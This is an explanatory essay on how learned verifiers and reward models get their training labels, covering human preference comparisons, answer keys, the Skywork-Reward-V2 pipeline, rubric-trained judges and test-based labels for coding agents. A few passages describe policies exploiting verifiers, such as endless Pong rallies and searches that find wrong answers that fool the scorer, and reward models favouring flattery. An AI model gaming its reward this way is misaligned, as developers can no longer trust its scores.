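# Where the training labels for learned verifiers come from

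## Learned verifiers and the labels that train them

A learned verifier is a model trained to judge another model's output, such as a chatbot's reply, a solution to a mathematics problem or a coding agent's changes to a program. It returns a score or a verdict. Developers use these scores in best-of-N selection, which samples N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. They also use them, with larger consequences, as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks repeatedly, each attempt receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward behaviour more likely. The model being trained is the *policy*, and the full record of its actions and observations on one task is a *trajectory*.

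A learned verifier is trained to reproduce *labels*, which are recorded verdicts, scores or preferences, so the labels set its standard for good work. They can come from paid contractors, domain experts, test suites, other language models or records of user behavior. Learned verifiers are appealing partly because nobody has to write down a rule for what counts as good work. This fits Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods using more computation tend to overtake hand-built knowledge. But the expert work may only move from writing reward rules to producing labels and selecting which of them to train on.

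Papers use the word "verifier" in different ways. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026), a paper on searching through candidate answers, reserves it for the check that defines correctness and calls the noisy score a reward model. Other papers call the learned model the verifier. In the broad sense, a learned verifier is any model trained to judge outputs. A *reward model* is a learned verifier that returns a number. A *judge*, or generative verifier, writes an analysis before giving its verdict.

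### Graders and verifiers

The alternative to a learned verifier is a hand-written grader, a program or fixed rule that gives the reward directly. A grader for mathematics extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key, while a grader for code runs a test suite. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by what people contribute. For a grader, people provide the target attached to each task, so every new task needs a new answer or set of tests, whereas for a learned verifier, their judgements go into a reusable evaluator.

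A learned verifier needs labels only while developers train it. It can then score attempts at problems that nobody has labelled, whereas a grader that uses an answer key needs the key for every attempt in a training run. Some learned verifiers still need a reference answer for each task. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) studies verifiers that read this answer alongside the response and learn only how to match the two.

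Comprehensive rules also take a long time to write and can still miss equivalent answers, such as "2 hours" and "120 minutes", as V, Rathee and Anand (2025) point out in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*. A learned verifier may handle that case, but its score is only an estimate of what its developers care about. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* expresses the gap as a conditional probability, the chance that an answer to a given prompt passes the real check if its score is *r*. If that chance does not rise with *r*, a higher score does not indicate a better answer.

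### Two origins

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks for which they had no reward function. Their system ran three processes at once. A policy controlled a simulated robot or played an Atari game, and trained on the reward predicted by a reward model. A person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour, and marked the better one, called a tie, or declined to compare. The reward model learned from the comparisons collected so far.

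With 700 human comparisons per task, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the simulated robotics tasks. On Atari, with 5,500 comparisons, the results were more mixed. Each of these human-feedback results comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The team also used 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which they saw no clear way to write a reward function.

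On a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels produced a better policy than synthetic labels computed from the task's true reward. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to asking labellers to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The hand-written reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus worked less well. The researchers' idea of good walking therefore still shaped the learned reward, through the instructions they gave contractors.

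The other origin of learned verifiers is work on math word problems. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems written by people. They fine-tuned a language model on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer and incorrect otherwise. About 7,500 training problems yield some 750,000 labelled solutions this way, without anyone having to read them. They then trained a separate model, the verifier, to predict the label from the problem and the solution.

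Cobbe and colleagues used this verifier at test time, not as a reward for training. They sampled 100 solutions per problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one. In the textbook chapter *Reward Modeling*, Lambert traces the outcome reward model to this work, which did not yet use that name.

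### How a label enters training

The comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected enter training through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score *r*. For two answers to the same prompt, one of which the labeller chose, Lambert writes the predicted probability of that choice as

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c}+e^{r_r}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)}}$$

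where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ that of the rejected one. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of this probability. Lambert's derivation is ordinary maximum likelihood: find the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable.

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the model predicts the recorded preference with 73% probability, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the label is flipped, the model gave the recorded preference a probability of only 27%, and the loss rises to 1.31. The increase equals the score gap for any pair, so a wrong label raises the loss most when the model was right and most confident. The flipped label also changes the scores more during training. At this gap, the slope of the loss has a size of 0.27 with the correct label and 0.73 with the flipped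 one, so the flipped label narrows the gap nearly three times as strongly as the correct label widens it.

To guard against such errors, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, however obvious the comparison. In the example, this lowers the predicted preference from 73% to about 71%. More usefully, it keeps the predicted probability of any recorded choice from falling below 5%, which caps the loss from one bad label at about 3.0.

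The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, and a reward of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. Whoever compares two bad answers must still pick a winner or call a tie.

Yes/no classification uses a different type of label, a verdict on each output alone. If all ten attempts at a problem fail, all ten get a "no". In the older design, which *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) calls discriminative, the network produces a score between 0 and 1 directly, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded verdict. Zhang and colleagues instead use the language model's existing ability to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They append the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and train the model to continue with the labelled word. The score is the probability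 of "Yes".

The model also gives some probability to other words, so a common variant divides the probability of "yes" by the sum of the probabilities of "yes" and "no". *SWE-RM* (2025) does this for whole trajectories of coding agents. If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.20, the normalised score is 0.75. The training loss, calculated from the original probabilities, would be 0.51 if the label were "yes" and 1.61 if it were "no".

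Neither method described so far trains the verifier to explain its judgment. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that writes out a check of the solution before answering yes or no, but training it requires written checks to imitate as well as labels. Reinforcement learning removes the need for written checks. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a judge a question and two answers, let it reason at any length, and reward it with 1 if its final verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The judge is itself a policy here, and a very simple hand-written grader scores it using the label as the answer key.

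The algorithm they use, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several verdicts on the same pair, subtracts the group's average reward from each verdict's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight verdicts match the label, the average is 0.75, so each matching verdict gets a weight of about +0.58 and each of the others gets −1.73. Training then makes the reasoning behind the six more likely and the reasoning behind the two much less likely. If the label were flipped, the two minority verdicts would get +1.73 each and the other six −0.58. When all eight verdicts agree, every weight is zero and the label provides no training signal.

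Rewarding a judge only for its verdict leaves its analysis unchecked, and a judge that guesses between two answers will match half the labels. Whitehouse and colleagues reduce the problem with a stricter rule that rewards the judge only if it picks the right answer in both orders of presentation. A judge that always prefers the answer it reads first gets half the available reward under the simple rule and none under the stricter one. A judge that guesses independently each time would still get the reward a quarter of the time.

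### Accuracy, coverage and freshness

All three methods take the label as given. The source of the labels affects how good the resulting verifier can be, and three properties of a source matter most.

*Accuracy* is how often the label is right. Even simple sources can be wrong in more than one way. The GSM8K answer key contains mistakes. After a round of repairs, Cobbe and colleagues had contractors re-solve a sample of the problems, and 1.7% still produced disagreement. A solution can also reach the right number through faulty reasoning and still be labelled "correct". *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists these false positives as the main drawback of labelling by outcome in reasoning tasks.

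A verifier does not necessarily learn every such error in its labels. Cobbe and colleagues show one solution that has a correct final answer but a bad explanation. It was labeled correct, but their verifier gave it a low score, which they consider right. They picked the example by hand, so it shows only that this can happen. It seems plausible that random errors partly cancel out over many thousands of labels, but errors that follow a pattern would not, because training picks up patterns.

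*Coverage* is the range of tasks that a source can label. Comparing final answers works only for tasks whose answer a program can match, and *Crossing the Reward Bridge* observes that this has kept much of the work in mathematics, code and logic puzzles. Human comparisons also cover tasks that people cannot do themselves, as long as they can recognise which result is better. However, people cannot always tell which result is better. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large joint torques from the standard rewards for their simulated robots, because a person watching a video cannot see torque. Their method also failed to get past the first level of the Atari game Qbert with human labels, and they suspected that the short clips were too confusing to judge. Yang and colleagues note that as tasks approach expert difficulty, human evaluators may themselves need help from a model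 to find the errors.

*Freshness* is whether the labelled outputs resemble those the policy produces now. Training moves the policy toward whatever the verifier rewards, which can take it away from the outputs the verifier learned from. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and policies that maximised it behaved strangely. In Pong, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The labels were accurate because they were synthetic, so the failure came only from their age.

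A similar problem can occur when the policy is fixed. Cobbe and colleagues found that their 6-billion-parameter verifier helped more as it ranked more solutions per problem, up to 400, after which results got worse. They attribute the decline to a wide enough search finding wrong solutions that fool the verifier. Reinforcement learning also searches for high scores, over far more attempts, and it trains the policy to produce more of the solutions that receive them.

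The obvious remedy is to label new outputs, and the effort this takes depends heavily on where the labels come from. Once a problem has an answer key, a program can label a fresh batch of solutions with almost no extra work. Contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds to label each pair of clips. That is little work for a video game, but it is a poor guide to how long a specialist would take to read a long proof.

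## Human comparisons: Skywork-Reward-V2

Comparing two chatbot answers takes longer than comparing two clips of a simulated robot. For Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of eight reward models from the company Skywork AI, annotators took ten seconds to five minutes per pair. At that pace, a small team cannot label tens of millions of pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) therefore had people label a small share of the data and used those labels to guide language models and reward models in labeling the rest.

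Their raw data, SynPref-40M, contains 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Each pair holds a conversation, two answers and an existing label that marks one answer as better. Language models wrote prompts or answers in over 99% of the data. Simply pooling such data did not help when Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the popular public datasets together. It averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

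These benchmarks contain prompts with two or more answers, one of which is known to be better. The score is roughly the percentage of prompts for which the reward model picks the better answer. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model based on Llama 3.1 averages 85.8, against 69.1 for the company's previous model of the same size and Llama generation. Both use the Bradley-Terry loss, so most of the difference probably comes from the data.

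### How people label a gold pair

Before a person judges a pair of answers, language models write five notes on it: the type of task, how objective the choice is, how controversial it is, which qualities a user would want in an answer, and a guideline for judging that pair. The team checked these notes on 500 items. People accepted the task category 96% of the time and the objectivity rating 87% of the time, and rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average.

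The annotator then picks the better answer under a written protocol. Factual claims require a web search. For code, the annotator has a language model run the program and check the result. Annotators may also consult leading chatbots or models specialised in mathematics, but they may not leave the whole judgement to a model. To save time on objective questions, the team had models mark each answer as correct or incorrect in advance. If an annotator cannot tell which answer is better, the team drops the pair.

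The results are the *gold* labels. Liu and colleagues call this human annotation because a person always makes the final decision, but much of the information behind that decision comes from search engines and language models. The team found that models were more reliable than its annotators on many mathematics and coding questions, since few annotators are experts in all of those subjects.

Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the authors, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months. That comes to about 80,000 to 120,000 labels, less than 0.5% of the 26 million pairs used to train the main models. The paper also gives a looser bound of 500,000 human-verified pairs. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 per label, the gold set would have cost less than $100,000.

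### Errors decide what to label next

The first stage of the pipeline repeats a loop eight times. The team trains a reward model on *silver* labels from language models and tests it on the gold pairs. They then look for new pairs that resemble the ones that were difficult for the reward model.

For each gold pair, let *p* be the probability that the reward model assigns to the human choice under the Bradley-Terry formula. The number of similar pairs to fetch from the unverified pool is

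$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. If the reward model agrees with the annotator at *p* = 0.7, then 8 × 0.3 is 2.4, and the system fetches 3 pairs. At *p* = 0.95 it fetches only 1. If the model prefers the wrong answer, it fetches 8, however narrow the mistake.

This focuses the labelling heavily on pairs similar to those the reward model gets wrong. Suppose the model gets 70 of 100 gold pairs right, each with *p* = 0.9, and the other 30 wrong. The 70 correct predictions add one new pair each, while the 30 errors add 240 in total, or 77% of the new pairs. The system measures similarity using both the conversation and the five notes, so it can match pairs that call for similar judgements as well as pairs on the same topic.

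A second search works in the opposite direction, finding gold pairs similar to each newly fetched pair. The system puts up to eight of these gold pairs, with their human labels and notes, in the prompts of several language models. Each model judges the new pair more than once, with the two answers in random order. The team combines each model's verdicts, then combines the results across models, so that no single model's bias determines the silver label. The loop collected about a million pairs over the eight rounds.

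### Filtering the rest without people

The second stage covers the remaining tens of millions of pairs, none of which initially had a human label. It uses the best reward model from the loop and a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified pairs.

One filter keeps an existing label whenever the best reward model gives it a probability above 0.5, which means only that the label matches the model's preference. Language models judge the remaining pairs again, with gold examples in the prompt. Another filter keeps a label only if it matches the preference of the gold reward model and that of either the best reward model or the language models. About 5 million pairs passed this second filter without any new notes or labels.

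Liu and colleagues kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. For an experimental model, they also used pairs from the discarded pool with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. This raised the benchmark average from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many discarded labels were backwards. The team did not have the budget to check that pool thoroughly.

Using reward models as filters could simply reinforce their own mistakes. To test this, the team asked people to judge random samples of the filtered pairs. With the best and gold reward models combined, people agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. With two older Skywork models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%, so the human-guided loop produced a much better filter. Still, if people disagreed with 14% of all 26 million labels, there would be about 3.6 million errors, and errors shared by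 the two reward models are likely to follow a pattern.

### What the human work added

To find out which part of the human labelling mattered, Liu and colleagues varied what annotators could see and use. They took a seed reward model that averaged 71.0 and retrained it with added data labelled in three ways.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model, no added labels | 71.0 | |
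| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, with the model-written notes | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and model assistance | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same annotators worked under all three conditions. Each condition used a different subset of the data because annotators might remember pairs they had already seen. The team trained reward models on the three subsets beforehand and found that the models' scores differed by up to 0.6 points. This is more than the 0.4 points gained from bare choices, so the experiment does not show that bare choices helped. The gain from the full protocol is well above 0.6 points.

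A separate ablation compared ways of curating a random sample of unverified pairs. Curation by language models without human examples added 0.1 points, which may be noise, while human curation added 2.3 over the seed model. Showing the language models similar gold pairs added 0.9 points over their unaided labels. On an earlier 16-million-pair version of the dataset, training on an additional 12 million uncurated pairs did not beat the seed model, but about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters.

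Both component ablations cover only the first of the eight rounds, since each round depends on the one before and takes a long time to label. One comparison covers all eight, using the same pairs but leaving all the curation to a reward model and language models, without human examples. By the last round this version scored 74.2, against 79.0 with human guidance. With reversed pairs included, the gap was wider, at 74.5 against 83.0. Human labels had still helped to select the pairs used in the version without human guidance.

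The result may also soon be out of date. In the early rounds the language-model judges included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and Liu and colleagues say they could not afford to use the latest reasoning models at scale. They later combined all the models from the annotation process into a single judge, which averaged 86.0 on the benchmarks, about the same as the finished 8-billion-parameter reward model. The combined judge did better than the reward model on questions with a checkable answer and worse on most of the others. It included newer models with web search, so the 0.1-point gain from the first round may understate what models could do alone by the end of the project.

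Benchmark scores are an imperfect measure because most of the benchmarks' labels are synthetic or automatic, so the team also compared its models with human choices on an internal set of pairs. The 8-billion-parameter model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. The team then used the reward model for reinforcement learning on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The resulting chatbot averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 when the reward came from an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model. These experiments test finished reward models, so they do not show how much the human labels contributed relative to the rest of the pipeline.

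### How far people agree

Liu and colleagues also relabelled the gold pairs in several ways and compared the results with the original labels. People without language-model tools matched 81% of the labels on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. If the original and new annotators make mistakes independently and at the same rate, each is wrong about 11% of the time on objective questions and about 14% on subjective ones.

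Language models alone matched 75% of the objective labels and 63% of the subjective ones. When given similar human-labelled pairs as examples, they matched 93% and 84%, more than people without tools. The comparison favours the models, though, because the original annotators had also used language models. The gold set also leaves out many difficult cases, because annotators prioritised objective and uncontroversial pairs and dropped those they could not decide. Agreement on ordinary conversations is therefore probably lower.

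HelpSteer3, a public dataset from NVIDIA, records human choices between answers along with the annotators' written reasons. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of judges and reward models on HelpSteer3's held-out pairs, and the most accurate one agreed with the recorded choice 79% of the time. Some of the remaining 21% may be disagreement among people rather than errors by the judge, but accuracy against one recorded choice cannot distinguish the two.

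Disagreement between preference labels can do harm beyond adding noise. In preliminary experiments, Liu and colleagues found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to pick up superficial cues such as text formatting. They did not study this closely enough to include it in the main paper, but it is at least plausible, because a model can still learn a cue that both sets of labels share when the labels contradict each other on substance.

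### Shared biases

Annotators can also agree with one another because of shared biases. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on learning from human feedback, lists several. People tend to favour longer answers, certain kinds of formatting, and flattery, including answers that agree with what the user already believes. The opening of an answer can also influence their choice too much. Lambert considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and correct in training than flattery, partly because few people think to mention flattery in the labelling instructions.

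One proposed safeguard is to have different people write the prompt and judge the answers, because someone who puts a mistaken belief into a prompt may well prefer an answer consistent with it. However, a multi-turn conversation normally continues from the answer the user chose, so having someone else choose would interrupt it. Lambert credits John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, with raising the question of whether to separate these roles.

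RM-Bench measures how much style affects a reward model's choices. It compares answers that differ slightly in content, and varies their style separately. An older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model picked the correct answer 71.9% of the time when the styles matched, but 42.1% of the time, worse than guessing, when the wrong answer had the more attractive style. The new 8-billion-parameter model scored 95.0% and 86.5% in the same two conditions. The older model had trained on a mixture of human and synthetic preferences, so its weakness may not come from the human labels alone.

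Liu and colleagues also trained a reward model on 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models. Of all the datasets they tested, this one produced the model with the highest score on a benchmark of human preferences, 69.4, although that benchmark also draws its pairs from Chatbot Arena. The same model scored only 58.4 on RM-Bench, while models trained on several mixtures with mostly synthetic labels scored above 70. A reward model can evidently get better at predicting what people choose without getting better at telling substance from style.

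### What companies do not publish

The Skywork paper is unusual in describing its annotation process in detail. Outsiders do not know how much of the preference data for the most widely used chatbots comes from people and how much from models. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model has released both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Standard contracts with data vendors often forbid the buyer to publish the data. Companies also collect ratings from users of their products, which they sometimes use for training and sometimes only for evaluation.

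Some of the commercial process is known. The buyer and the vendor first agree on long instructions that cover priorities and corner cases. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, delivery takes six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the late ones. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that they never used in a final model.

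Much of this money pays for comparisons on new outputs, which Lambert advises collecting from the model in training or its close relatives. Skywork instead gathered old answers from many different models, after trying to generate new answers to the collected prompts and finding that it could not afford to do so at scale. Its reinforcement learning results show that old pairs can still produce a useful reward, but not how much better new ones would have been. People outside the companies can't easily make that comparison because they lack access to commercial data.

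### Training on reasons as well as choices

A preference label usually records very little of what the annotator thought. On some interfaces, annotators rate how strongly they prefer one answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a single winner before training. Liu and colleagues consider the missing information a basic flaw in preference data, because the label does not identify what made one answer better.

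The EnGRICH method trains judges on that missing information. Unlike J1, it also rewards the quality of the judge's analysis. Li and colleagues used 60,000 preference pairs. They had the annotators' written reasons for 12,000 of them, all from HelpSteer3, and only the choice for the other 48,000.

A teacher model, Qwen3.7-Max, first converts the human reasons for each of the 12,000 pairs into a rubric, a short list of points that a good analysis should make, such as that Response B gets a multiplication wrong. A smaller model then learns to write such rubrics from the question and the two answers, without seeing the human reasons or the preferred answer. A third model, the checker, learns from the teacher's labels to compare the judge's analysis with the rubric and mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect.

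With *m* matched points, *u* missing and *e* incorrect, the analysis receives the score

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

An analysis that makes three points correctly, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. In training, a wrong verdict gets a reward of 0, and a correct one gets 1 + 0.5*q*, which here is 1.33. Good reasons therefore never make up for a wrong verdict, but they do raise the reward for a correct one, so the judge can still learn from a group of eight attempts that all reach the right verdict.

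If all eight attempts are wrong, the system picks one at random and shows the judge the rubric and the checker's marks, but not the correct choice. The judge tries again, and if it succeeds, the new attempt replaces the failed one. The rubric writer also keeps learning throughout this training, earning a higher reward when its rubrics give better scores to analyses that ended in the right verdict. Only the judge is used after training.

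Starting from Qwen3-4B, EnGRICH averaged 69.2 on seven benchmarks, compared with 65.9 for the same reinforcement learning on choices alone. With Gemma3-12B, the scores were 70.3 and 67.4. For Qwen3-4B, the largest gains came on a benchmark of human preferences in instruction following (6.4 points) and one of writing quality (5.1 points). The gain on RM-Bench was only 1.3 points. These results are consistent with written reasons mattering most where quality is hard to reduce to a checkable fact.

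The gain also carried over to training a policy. Li and colleagues trained a small chatbot for 100 steps with each of the Gemma3-12B judges. Its score on a test of strict instruction following fell from 84.8 to 83.7 with the choice-only judge and rose to 87.1 with the EnGRICH judge.

It is harder to say how much of this comes from the human reasons. An existing method, RC-GRPO, rewards a judge for agreeing with the human reasons, so it could train only on the 12,000 pairs that have them. On Qwen3-4B it averaged 65.9, the same as choice-only training on all 60,000 pairs. This suggests that a choice with a reason is as useful for training as several choices without one. However, the 12,000 pairs might simply be better data, and Li and colleagues don't report a choice-only run on them to check this.

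In an ablation that froze the rubric writer after its initial training on human reasons, the Qwen3-4B scores averaged only 66.2, barely above choice-only training. Most of the gain depended on the rubric writer's later training, in which four-fifths of the pairs included only the human choice. It seems that the reasons gave the rubric writer a useful starting point, and that ordinary preference labels produced much of the remaining gain.

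It is also unclear how much the teacher model contributed. Li and colleagues varied the number of pairs with reasons from zero to 12,000 and report that more reasons gave better judges. But each added reason also came with a rubric and further training labels from the teacher, Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model than the judge. To separate the effect of the reasons from that of the teacher, the teacher would have to write rubrics for the same pairs without seeing what the annotators wrote.

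## Test results: SWE-RM and coding agents

Tests can label attempts at coding tasks, much as an answer key labeled the GSM8K solutions. Research on coding agents mostly uses *issues*, the bug reports and feature requests that users file for open-source software on GitHub. Developers who fix an issue usually submit new tests along with the changed code. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass on the new, so they can also check anyone else's fix.

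An agent receives the text of the issue and the old code, but not the tests. It searches files, runs commands and edits the code, then submits its changes as a *patch*. A program applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the original fix, often with older tests that should still pass. The whole trajectory gets the label "resolved" if the patch passes and "unresolved" if it doesn't. An agent that finds the cause of a bug but makes a typo in its last edit therefore gets the same label as one that changes nothing.

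### SWE-Gym

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, built the first public collection of real GitHub tasks on which agents can train in this way. A script extracted 64,689 tasks from 358 Python projects, but these lacked a working environment for running the tests. Old code often needs old versions of other software, which the team had to configure largely by hand. They did this for 11 projects and got 2,438 usable tasks from about 200 hours of their time, or about five minutes per task.

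As a final check, the team confirmed that the developers' patch passed more tests than the original code. This check catches broken environments, but a task can pass it even if its tests reject other correct patches.

Pan and colleagues used the tasks to train a verifier as well as an agent. They collected 1,318 successful trajectories, 443 from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 875 from their own fine-tuned model. For each group, they added as many failures as successes, so the verifier could not predict the label from the group alone. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 GitHub tasks, their agent resolved 20.6% in a single attempt and 32.0% when the verifier chose among 16 attempts. At least one of the 16 attempts succeeded on 42.8% of the tasks, so the verifier achieved about half of the possible gain.

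### Which test results to train on

*SWE-RM*, a paper from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a much larger verifier of the same type. The researchers ran two Qwen coding models and Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks from SWE-Gym and three later collections, gathering over 400,000 trajectories. They removed incomplete trajectories, those with faulty tool calls, and every task on which no attempt had succeeded, which left about 100,000 trajectories from roughly 170 projects.

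Besides best-of-N selection, the team measured two properties of the scores. *AUC* is the chance that a randomly chosen resolved trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen unresolved one, so random scores would give about 0.5. *Calibration error* measures how far the scores are from actual success rates. If trajectories with scores around 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, that group has a gap of 0.3. The team sorted the scores into ten groups and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

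With 500 training trajectories, the calibration error was 0.481, about seven times the error with 100,000. Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories sometimes picked worse attempts when they had more to choose from, as the GSM8K verifier did beyond 400 solutions. Selection improved little beyond 25,000 trajectories, but the scores of resolved and unresolved attempts kept moving apart.

The team then kept the amount of data fixed and varied the ratio of resolved to unresolved trajectories. They tested each verifier on attempts by two agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

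| Resolved to unresolved | Calibration error, Flash | Best of 32, Flash | Calibration error, Max | Best of 32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 62.0% | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 60.8% | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 61.0% | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 61.6% | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 60.2% | 0.541 | 70.6% |

SWE-RM uses a 2:1 ratio of successes to failures, which gave the highest AUC for both agents. There were too few successes to test a higher ratio. The differences in selection were small, and for Max the 1:4 ratio did better than 2:1 by four tasks out of 500.

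Part of the improvement in calibration may come from matching the share of successes in the training data to the agents' success rates. In a single attempt, Flash resolves 51.6% of the benchmark's tasks and Max 67.0%. At a ratio of 1:8, only 11% of the training trajectories are successes, so a verifier will tend to score these agents too low. At 2:1 the share is 67%, the same as Max's success rate. Matching can't be the whole explanation, because 1:1 is closer than 2:1 to Flash's success rate but gave a higher error. If matching matters, though, a weaker agent or a harder set of tasks might need a different ratio.

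The results also depended on which policies generated the training trajectories. A mixture of the tested agent's own trajectories and Claude's gave the highest AUC for both agents. For Flash, it also cut the calibration error to 0.033, from 0.148 with the agent's own trajectories alone. For Max, the agent's own trajectories gave slightly better calibration and selection than the mixture. Pan and colleagues had already found that mixing helped. With eight attempts per task, their mixed data gave a resolve rate of 27%, while the rate levelled off at around 22% with data from GPT-4o and Claude alone.

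The SWE-RM team chose a mixture of tasks drawn mainly from SWE-rebench, which an automated pipeline collects from GitHub. SWE-rebench had the highest AUC of any single source, but SWE-smith, a collection of synthetic issues, gave better-calibrated scores. The case for the final mixture is not strong, because SWE-Gym and SWE-smith together did about as well on all three measures without any SWE-rebench data.

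A verifier's maximum input length also limits which trajectories it can score. In one test, a verifier limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the trajectories, while a limit of 256,000 covered all of them and raised the best-of-32 result from 67.4% to 74.4%. Pan and colleagues had trained their verifier only on trajectories under 32,000 tokens. When the SWE-RM team used that verifier to choose among 32 attempts by Flash, the chosen attempts resolved 51.2% of tasks, no better than a single attempt.

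In all these experiments, the tests and their verdicts stayed the same. The researchers chose which verdicts to train on and had to compare many trained verifiers to find out which selection worked.

### Equal at selection, opposite in training

Two early verifiers in *SWE-RM*, each trained on 20,000 trajectories, differed only in these data choices. Verifier A's data had a 2:1 ratio and came from several policies and task sources. Verifier B's data had a 1:4 ratio, with trajectories only from policies other than the one being trained and tasks only from SWE-rebench. In best-of-N selection, A raised the resolve rate by 4.7 points and B by 4.5. But as rewards for reinforcement learning, A led to steady improvement, while B made training unstable until it collapsed.

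Best-of-N selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, whereas reinforcement learning uses every score. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task, two correct and two wrong. One verifier gives the correct attempts 0.9 and 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.2 and 0.1. Another gives the correct attempts 0.9 and 0.2 and the wrong ones 0.7 and 0.6. Best-of-N picks a correct attempt with either verifier. But reinforcement learning moves the policy toward attempts that score above the average and away from those below it. The second verifier's average is 0.6, so training would discourage the correct attempt that scored 0.2 and encourage the wrong one that scored 0.7.

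This fits the team's measurements. B's AUC was 0.095 lower than A's, and its calibration error was about three times as high. B often gave low scores to resolved trajectories and high scores to unresolved ones.

The paper's appendix tries to explain the role of both measures mathematically. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

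where $r(\tau)$ is the score of trajectory $\tau$ and $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy produces it. The gradient is the direction of change that makes the trajectory more likely, and the score determines how far training moves in that direction. The ideal update replaces the score with 1 for a correct trajectory and 0 for an incorrect one. In this setting, 1 − AUC is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the incorrect trajectory gets the larger reward.

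Contrary to another claim in the appendix, perfectly calibrated scores do not always produce the ideal update on average. If half of all attempts are correct and a verifier gives every attempt 0.5, it is perfectly calibrated, but the rewards are all equal and the average update is zero. Calibration also matters less when the algorithm subtracts the group's average, as it did here, because overrating every attempt by the same amount then does no damage. It seems more likely that B failed because it ranked attempts at the same task badly. Its AUC is only indirect evidence for that, because the team calculated AUC over all tasks together, and a verifier can raise it by recognising easy tasks. A and B also differ in three data choices, so the experiment does not identify which of them caused the collapse.

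### Adding the verifier to the tests

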